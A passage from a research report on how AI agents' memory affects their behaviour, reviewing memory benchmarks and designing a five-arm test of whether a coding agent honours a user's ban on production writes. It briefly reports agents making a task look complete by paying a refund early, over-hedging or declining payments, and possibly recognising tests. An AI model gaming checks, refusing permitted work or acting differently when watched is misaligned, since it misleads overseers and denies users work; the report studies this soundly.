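Finding more evidence also didn't always improve the answers. On a set of multi-session chats, the search found 86.4% of the evidence and the window contained 64.4%, but answers based on the window had a slightly higher F1, at 0.186 against 0.177. The same small model judged whether answers were faithful to the evidence, so the faithfulness scores are weak support for any ranking. The token counts are also hard to reconcile. LoCoMo turns average about 20 tokens, so five retrieved turns should total a few hundred tokens at most, but the search reportedly averaged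 5,126.

### MemoryArena: tasks that depend on earlier sessions

A system can do well on all these recall tests and still not use its memory when it acts. MemoryArena (He et al., ICML 2026) tests this with 701 tasks in shopping, travel, web search and formal reasoning (mathematics and physics). Each task is a chain of subtasks, and the agent does each subtask in a separate session.

| Domain | Tasks | Subtasks per task | Average trace, tokens | What later subtasks depend on |
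|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 150 | 6 | 41,500 | Features of products already bought |
| Group travel | 270 | 5–9 | 40,600 | Plans of the other travellers |
| Web search | 221 | 2–16 | 122,400 | Earlier conditions and findings |
| Mathematics | 40 | 2–16 | 18,100 | Lemmas already derived |
| Physics | 20 | 2–12 | 14,100 | Results already derived |

In one shopping task, the agent buys a television, then a compact soundbar, then a wall mount. The instructions for the third purchase say that a compact soundbar goes with an articulating mount, not a low-profile one, but they don't repeat which soundbar the agent bought. An agent with the full history chose the right mount, but one that used keyword search didn't retrieve the word "compact" and bought the wrong one.

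In the travel domain, one person's itinerary is fixed and five to eight others join the trip one at a time. Someone might ask to share a dinner with another traveller, or want a hotel rated at least two levels above that traveller's. For web search, the researchers took hard research questions, removed those an agent could answer in one go, and split the rest into conditions that arrive one by one. For formal reasoning, experts in mathematics and physics broke the central claims of research papers into intermediate steps.

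The success rate is the share of whole tasks that the agent completes. A shopping or travel task counts as complete only if every purchase or plan is right, while tasks in the other domains are judged only on the final answer. A separate progress score is the share of subtasks completed.

### Results with the same task model

The table shows success rates when the same model carries out the tasks with different memories. It omits shopping and travel, where every success rate was zero except for 0.01 with full history in shopping, but the averages include both.

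| Memory | Web search | Mathematics | Physics | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Letta | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Mem0 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| MIRIX | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Search by meaning | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
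| MemoRAG | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| GraphRAG | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The first five systems listed below full history are memory agents, most of which use a model to extract or rewrite what they store. The last four are retrieval systems, which search a record of earlier sessions. On average, the retrieval systems do slightly better than full history and the memory agents do slightly worse.

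However, the average gives each column equal weight, so the 20 physics tasks count as much as the 221 web searches. If every task counted equally, full history would succeed on about 5%, Mem0 on 9%, and keyword search on 11%, and all the memory agents would match or beat full history. So the overall ranking depends on how much weight web search gets.

He and colleagues say that external memory brought consistent gains in web search and formal reasoning. Their table supports this in web search for every system except GraphRAG, but not in formal reasoning, where all five memory agents had lower success rates than full history in both mathematics and physics. Two of them beat it on a progress score, Letta in physics and Mem0 with a graph in mathematics. Among the retrieval systems, only GraphRAG had a higher success rate than full history in both subjects.

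Their explanation doesn't fit formal reasoning well either. They argue that the long context in both domains exceeds what the agent can reason over effectively, but the mathematics and physics traces are the shortest in the benchmark.

Full history had a clearer advantage in shopping and travel on partial scores. In travel, it satisfied 52% of the travellers' constraints, compared with 45% to 51% for retrieval and at most 36% for the memory agents. It was also faster, at an average of 74 seconds per subtask. The retrieval systems took 90 to 107 seconds and the memory agents 99 to 133.

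The paper calls the task model GPT-5-mini in some places and GPT-5.1-mini in others. The comparison between memories still holds if the same model ran throughout, but it isn't safe to compare the absolute scores with those from other studies.

### Why the agents fail

In one example from the web search domain, an early mistake persisted into the final answer. The first condition was only that the person's first degree came from a different university than their later ones, and the agent picked Barack Obama. It then checked whether he had named a location and attended a certain society's convention, and gave him as the final answer with 95% confidence. The question was actually about the co-author of a scientific paper. The early guess stayed in the history and misled the later steps, and a memory that stored the guess would have caused the same problem.

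He and colleagues also tested how much correct information about the past would help by giving the full-history agent the right answers to earlier subtasks, with short descriptions of how to work them out. Success rose by 0.16 in mathematics but by only 0.05 in web search, to about 0.11, far below the 0.28 that keyword search achieved without this help. Because the correct answers were added to the long history and didn't replace it, the rest of the history may have continued to hurt performance. Testing this would require giving the agent the correct answers alone.

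Having the information in the prompt wasn't enough on the travel tasks either. The full-history agent satisfied 48% of the constraints that didn't depend on other travellers' choices, but only 15% of those at the end of a chain of four dependencies.

For one traveller, Letta produced a short summary that included the price of another traveller's lunch, and the agent found a breakfast within 10% of that price. The full-history agent missed the price. But a memory agent can fail when the summary omits details it needs. For a different group, Letta's summary left out the date and starting point of the trip, and the agent searched for flights from New York in 2026, although the group was leaving St. Petersburg in 2022.

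### Does a stronger model change the ranking?

He and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the task model. With full history, success in mathematics rose from 0.21 with the smaller model to 0.37, and the share of travel constraints satisfied rose from 52% to 89%. The two memory agents they tested, Letta and Mem0 with a graph, satisfied only 15% and 12% of the travel constraints. A model that reads long prompts well therefore benefits from having the original details, at least with traces of about 40,000 tokens.

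Scores on web search didn't improve. Full history scored 0.06 again, while the memory agents scored 0.21 and 0.23, search by meaning 0.27 and MemoRAG 0.35. Averaged over the five domains, full history scored 0.19, the memory agents 0.11 and 0.16, and the retrieval systems 0.23 and 0.26, so the groups kept the same order. These results cover only one stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

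### A vendor's matched comparison

In *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on the benchmark with GPT-5-mini. They all work for MemoryLake, which sells one of the four, and they declare this as a conflict of interest. The MemoryLake product stores conclusions, evidence and reusable lessons separately, and prioritizes conclusions when it assembles the prompt. The table shows how many whole tasks each system completed.

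| System | Mathematics (40) | Physics (20) | Travel (30) | Shopping (150) | Web search (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLake | 9 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mem0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Search by meaning | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Full history | 5 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Zhan and colleagues report an average success rate of 20.5% for MemoryLake and 13.6% for full history, the next best. MemoryLake completed 25 of the 260 tasks and each of the other three completed 17, a difference of eight tasks. The researchers didn't test whether the differences are statistically significant. When they scored MemoryLake's web searches twice with different output limits, its success rate changed from 20% to 15%, which is one task out of 20.

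The Mem0 result for web search also comes from a modified run. Mem0's service rejects any write of more than 100,000 tokens, and some search traces were longer. Without a change, the agent never reached a final question and completed none of the 20 tasks. The researchers cut the text of each write to fit, which left about a third of the content, and the agent then completed three tasks. The change was fair to Mem0, but the other systems ran without it.

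The study's travel results are consistent with those of He and colleagues. Full history satisfied 53% of the constraints, search by meaning 46%, MemoryLake 43% and Mem0 27%. In web search, full history and search by meaning each completed two tasks, which doesn't clearly reproduce the large advantage He and colleagues found for retrieval. With only 20 tasks, that tie is weak evidence against their larger study.

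Some of full history's failures in web search could be due to saturation instead of dilution. In the traces that Zhan and colleagues measured, a single sub-query produced a median of about 58,000 tokens and a maximum of about 217,000. At the median, six sub-queries would add up to about 350,000 tokens and fifteen to about 870,000. GPT-5-mini's window holds 400,000, so the longest chains couldn't have fitted in full.

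Of all the comparisons, these chains also come closest to a million tokens of history. EpBench has versions of that length, but the comparison that used it ran GPT-4o-mini, whose window holds only 128,000 tokens, so it presumably used a shorter version. A fair test at a million tokens would need a task model whose window can hold the whole history.

### When each approach wins

Full history is the better choice when it fits in the window, the model reads long prompts well, and the task depends on many exact details. The travel results are the best evidence, because they come from two studies and the advantage grew with the stronger model. There is little reason to use a store for a conversation of LoCoMo's length. With GPT-4.1-mini, MemMachine used about 2,700 input tokens per LoCoMo question, compared with roughly 16,000 for the full conversation. With a 90% discount for cached tokens, however,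 those 16,000 would cost as much as 1,600 new ones.

Retrieval of original text looks better when the history runs to 100,000 tokens or more, much of it is irrelevant, and the current request names what it needs. Most LongMemEval questions meet these conditions, as does web search in MemoryArena. Retrieval also helps a model that performs poorly on long prompts, as GPT-4o-mini did on EpBench. Once the history exceeds the context window, the alternative to retrieval is compaction.

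A store of extracted facts makes sense for stable preferences when there are many questions to answer on a tight budget and an occasional wrong answer does little harm. It is a poor fit for work that depends on dates, exact values or the latest version of a fact, unless the software can also search the original messages.

For the coding agent, these results favour keeping the full transcript for the first few sessions, then searching the original messages once the transcript grows long. They don't show how to make sure the agent remembers the ban on production writes. Even MemoryArena doesn't test whether an agent remembers a rule that the task doesn't mention, because its instructions specify which rules to apply or whose plans to check.

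## How to test whether memory changes behaviour as intended

Suppose the coding agent leaves the production database alone in its fifth session. The memory deserves the credit only if five things are true:

1. The software recorded the user's ban accurately.
2. It put that record in the prompt when the agent had to decide.
3. The record altered what the agent did.
4. The alteration was the one the user wanted.
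5. Nothing else changed, either in the set-up or in the agent's other behaviour.

If the agent can state the ban when asked, and couldn't have guessed it, the software must have stored it. A recall test therefore tests the first premise, but it tests the second, that the software retrieves the ban, only for the question asked. A search may find the ban when the question is about production access, because that question mentions the database, but miss it when the task is about customers' phone numbers. The other premises concern the agent's actions, which a recall test doesn't measure.

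A task score reflects what the agent does, but the agent might have avoided production even without the memory. Comparing the score with that of an agent without memory shows whether memory made a difference on average. The comparison doesn't show which records mattered, and the effects of helpful and harmful records can cancel out.

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined whether agents used their memories, as well as how many problems they solved. The agents attempted 500 real software problems with three memory systems, for 8,000 runs in all. They solved between 72.7% and 73.4% of the problems with memory, compared with 73.0% without it. A language model read the logs and judged every memory that had reached an agent. Most were irrelevant, and the agents left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused. Of the 714 memories they acted on, 421 helped and 16 did harm. Of the 383 runs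 with a helpful memory, 23% still failed. These judgements are interpretations, because nobody repeated the runs without the memory in question.

More logs wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) shows that if the software always retrieves the same number of records, the results can't determine how much any one of them contributes. A simple case makes this plausible. Let the chance of success be a baseline $b$ plus the values $v_i$ of the $k$ retrieved records:

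$$P(\text{success}) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i$$

If each prediction is a baseline plus the values of $k$ records, adding 0.1 to every record's value and subtracting $0.1k$ from the baseline leaves all the predictions the same. The same logs could therefore fit a store full of helpful records or one full of harmful ones. To find out which, a tester has to change a record and run the task again.

### Tests that score the action

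*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds each task from a complete tool call whose values come from earlier conversations. A model writes a request that omits those values, such as one to book "that flight". Another model then tries to reconstruct the call without the history, and the researchers keep the task only if that model fails. This produced 400 tasks. Experts checked a sample of 200 and judged that 91.3% required the memory.

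The F1 score for the values in the tool call was 10.0 without any memories, 30.7 with the best search method and 53.8 when the researchers supplied the right memories. Shen and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. But supplying the right memories raised the score by only 23 of the 69 points between the best search and a perfect score. Some of the remaining errors have little to do with memory, because the models did worst on values that the user never mentioned and the tool's defaults should have filled. Even so, the stronger memory systems had a larger share of errors in which the search found the evidence and the model didn't use it.

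*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 service tasks, such as reservations and orders, that continue over several sessions. A run succeeds only if the final database, the reply and the tool calls are all correct. Missing or wrong tool calls were the most common failure in all five models tested. Most of the skipped calls were checks, such as looking up a customer's membership benefits. Merin and colleagues infer that the agents treated old history as current. This is plausible, but the agents might have skipped the same checks without any history, and the benchmark doesn't include that comparison.

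The best model, Gemma4-31B, completed 78% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48% all three times. The outcome varied on about 30% of the tasks even though the memory was the same, so comparing one run with a record to one run without it gives very weak evidence of the record's effect.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) describes tests that make it easier to attribute a success to memory. In one session, a user agrees on, say, a refund amount and tells the agent not to act on it yet. A later session may change the amount, and the final task requires the latest one. A program checks that the latest amount appears nowhere in the task's input or the starting database. In the main tests on GPT-4.1-mini, agents without memory completed none of these tasks. Some agents paid the refund as soon as it was agreed, which made the later task look complete, so the program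 now counts only changes made during that task.

When a fact had changed and the agent retrieved memories by similarity of meaning, the prompt contained the latest value 55 times, but the agent acted on it 30 times. The prompt sometimes contained the old value too, so part of the problem was telling which value was current.

### Adaptation that no request mentions

Many requests in these tests contain hints that something earlier matters. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a benchmark with fewer hints. It covers users' preferences for how an assistant behaves, such as whether it should ask before acting. Four simulated users never state these preferences, but react to what the assistant does over 99 sessions. Each user changes five preferences during the sessions.

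Across four models, assistants with search-based memories chose the preferred behaviour no more often than assistants without memory. Assistants with a memory file made better choices, but they also applied preferences in contexts where those preferences didn't hold. However, the assistant has to select a setting through a tool at each decision, which draws attention to the choice. Each memory system also builds its history from what its own assistant did, so the assistants differ in their experiences as well as their memories. This is realistic, but it makes it harder to identify what caused a difference in behaviour.

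*ImplicitMemBench* (2026) focuses even less on recall. It tests whether a model learns a procedure from minimal exposure, carries themes over from earlier text, or forms an automatic response after repeated pairings.

### Changing single records

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest deletion experiment, in *Is this machine playing?*. Agents running Claude Opus 4.7 explored a simulated island for 30 hours and kept notes in text files. The researchers erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files and compared five runs that used the edited files with five that used the originals.

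A record can help an agent with one task and get in the way of another. One agent had noted that throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers of five. The agent built six towers on average with the note and two without it, while its scores on the other three goals didn't change. Another agent wrongly believed that it had to build towers by throwing blocks because placing them was unreliable. Erasing this belief improved its tallest-tower score. Erasing a throwing technique from a third agent's files increased the time it took to land a block on a peak from 60 seconds to 19 minutes, but the agent then got more objects onto the peak by placing them.

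With five runs in each group, the statistical test can detect only differences so large that the groups barely overlap. The result for the towers is convincing, but the test could have missed moderate effects on the scores that appeared unchanged. Erasing notes also shortens the files.

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) tested agents on the same 231 browser tasks with different memories. To control for the effect of added text, they matched the lengths of the helpful and conflicting memories and included a third memory from another task on the same website. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

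| Model | No memory | Helpful | Conflicting | From another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8 | 36.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5 | 53.2 | 1.3 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 42.0 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.9 | 62.3 | 6.9 | 31.2 |

The memory from another task changed the results by at most 2.6 points, so the content of the other two memories caused nearly all of their effect. This is strong evidence about how agents use a memory they are given, but the experiment doesn't test memory writing or retrieval because the researchers put each memory directly into the prompt.

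### Five arms for the production ban

A fuller test covers everything from the first session to the agent's action. It needs a task in which an agent that doesn't know about the ban might or might not break it. In the fifth session, for example, the user says that customers' phone numbers lack country codes and asks the agent to fix them. The agent can reach the test database and a copy of the production database that looks like the real one. The intended action is to try the script on the test database and ask the user before running it on production. The logs show whether the agent does this.

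Every run uses the same model, files and task, and only the record differs between the five arms.

| Arm | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Present | Has the user state the ban in session one, then lets the memory system handle it |
| Absent | Runs the same sessions without the ban |
| Reversed | Stores by hand that the agent may write to production without asking |
| Replaced | Stores by hand an irrelevant sentence as long as the ban |
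| In the prompt | Puts the ban's exact words in the prompt for the task |

The hand-written records need the same search key as a correctly stored ban, so that the software retrieves them whenever it would retrieve the ban. The test needs the replaced arm because a search that always returns ten records fills the gap in the absent arm with the next record on the list.

The effect of the memory is the percentage of runs with the intended action in the present arm, minus the percentage in the absent arm. The measure of influence in the section on salience is also a with-and-without difference.

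The other arms help to explain a small or missing effect. The percentages below are invented.

| What is happening | Present | Absent | Reversed | Replaced | In the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memory works | 90 | 50 | 15 | 50 | 90 |
| Writing fails | 50 | 50 | 15 | 50 | 90 |
| Retrieval fails | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Use fails | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Any extra record makes the agent more careful | 70 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

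The reversed record skips the write step. If it changes the agent's behaviour but the system's own record of the ban doesn't, the search and the model both work, and the write step must have lost or distorted the ban. If only the copy in the prompt has an effect, the search is failing. If even that copy has no effect, the model isn't using the ban. Asking the agent, in a separate copy of the session, to state the rule then shows whether the ban has lost salience.

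If the model doesn't use a record, its behaviour won't show whether the record was stored and retrieved correctly, so the tester should also read the store and the retrieval log. A model may also reject a reversed record because it grants a dangerous permission. The log distinguishes this from a retrieval failure by showing that the record reached the model.

The design suits text stores best because researchers cannot yet delete one memory from a model's weights without changing related knowledge, as *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out.

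### Delay, distraction and correction

The tester should vary the delay and the number of unrelated sessions separately. To test for decay, the tester moves the clock forward 40 days without adding sessions. To test for competition between records, the tester adds 20 or 80 unrelated sessions without moving the clock. If the memory's effect shrinks only when the clock moves, the decay setting is the likely cause.

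Next, the user lifts the ban in a later session. The share of runs in which the agent asks first should fall towards the level of the reversed arm. If it stays at 90%, the agent is still following the old record. If the user gives permission for a single night, the share should fall that night and rise again the next morning.

The type of memory can make a large difference. In Mishra and Mishra's main comparison of three models, agents that searched their memory by meaning completed between 30% and 95% of the tasks with changed facts, depending on the model and the domain. Agents with a summary that the software rewrote after each session, so that it kept the latest value, completed 80% to 100%.

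Tests of outdated memories also need a comparison group with no memory. In *MemTransfer* (2026), a route from earlier episodes had become blocked. Among agents that tried it anyway, those with the full history or stored episodes still reached the goal about 30% of the time, compared with only 12% for those without any memory of earlier episodes. Without that comparison, the 30% rate would look like harm from an outdated memory.

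Finally, the agent's behaviour on some tasks shouldn't change. It should still write freely to the test database and restyle a button as it did before. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports a similar check for a whole component. When the researchers removed a robot agent's control over when to consult its memory, success fell by 17.2 points on the ten tasks that needed notes and by 3.0 on the other six.

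Without such tasks, a model that is only being cautious can appear to use memory well. When Chen and colleagues added a warning to verify memories before acting, the harm that conflicting memories did to Qwen3.5-27B's performance fell by 17.2 points, but the benefit from helpful memories also fell by 11.0 points. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) similarly found that prompting methods, including one that supplied the user's preference history, often made models hedge everywhere, even where the user's preferences were well established.

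### How many runs it takes

Suppose the agent takes the intended action in 70% of runs with the ban and 50% without it. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5\bigr)}{(0.7 - 0.5)^2} \approx 90$$

runs, or 450 for the five arms. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 385 per arm.

These figures assume independent runs, but runs of the same task tend to turn out alike, so each adds less information. With $m$ runs per task and a correlation $\rho$ between them, the required number of runs grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Adding tasks is therefore much better than adding repetitions. If $\rho$ is 0.1, an arm could run 90 tasks once each or 30 tasks four times each, but with only ten tasks it would need 81 runs of each.

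The factor applies in full when each arm has its own tasks. Using the same tasks and starting conditions in every arm keeps differences in difficulty out of the comparison, although the record may still help more on some tasks than on others. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) matched its arms this way and found that 29 of 100 robot episodes succeeded only with retrieval. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and some of the 29 may have succeeded by luck. Mishra and Mishra allowed for related runs by treating sessions about the same people and facts as one unit in their statistics.

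An agent can still be unsafe even if memory has a significant effect on its behaviour. If it respected the ban in all 90 runs, its true violation rate could be as high as 3%. Memory could also have changed performance on the unrelated tasks without producing a significant difference, because with 90 runs per arm and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 percentage points either way.

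### What these tests can miss

Deleting one record has no effect if another contains the same information. The ban may also be in a summary, a lesson about migrations or a comment in a script. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found this kind of redundancy within a model's written reasoning. Changing one value in the reasoning had only 23% to 28% of the effect of swapping the whole passage. In one case, the edited line listed a file as unlocked, but the agent apparently followed an unedited conclusion further down that the file should be left alone.

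Cloos and colleagues dealt with this by erasing every mention. A tester can also delete two suspected copies separately and then together. If the action changes only when both are gone, either copy alone is enough to maintain the ban. The same behaviour can also come from the model's general training, since many models are careful with production databases anyway. Testing an arbitrary rule, such as a retry limit of seven, avoids this problem.

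The agent may also recognise the test. If it then avoids production in every arm, the avoidance rate in the arm without the ban approaches 100%, leaving no room to measure the memory's effect. Recognition would usually make the memory look less effective than it is, unless the planted record itself reveals the test. Copying tasks and memory stores from the team's real work reduces the risk but can't rule it out.

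A cautious agent can score the same as one whose memory has failed. When Mishra and Mishra tested Claude Opus 4.8, its memory was working, since it quoted the agreed refund amounts. But it sometimes declined to pay because it could trace those amounts only to the customer's claims, and refusing may have been the right decision. Even with the full history, it completed 75% of the tasks, while the three models in the main comparison completed all of them.

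The tester has to define the intended action before the first run, because otherwise almost any result can count as a success. Mishra and Mishra published their hypotheses in advance. For the production ban, the tester should also decide beforehand how to score an agent that refuses the whole job, one that asks but doesn't wait for an answer, and one that asks permission even to write to the test database.
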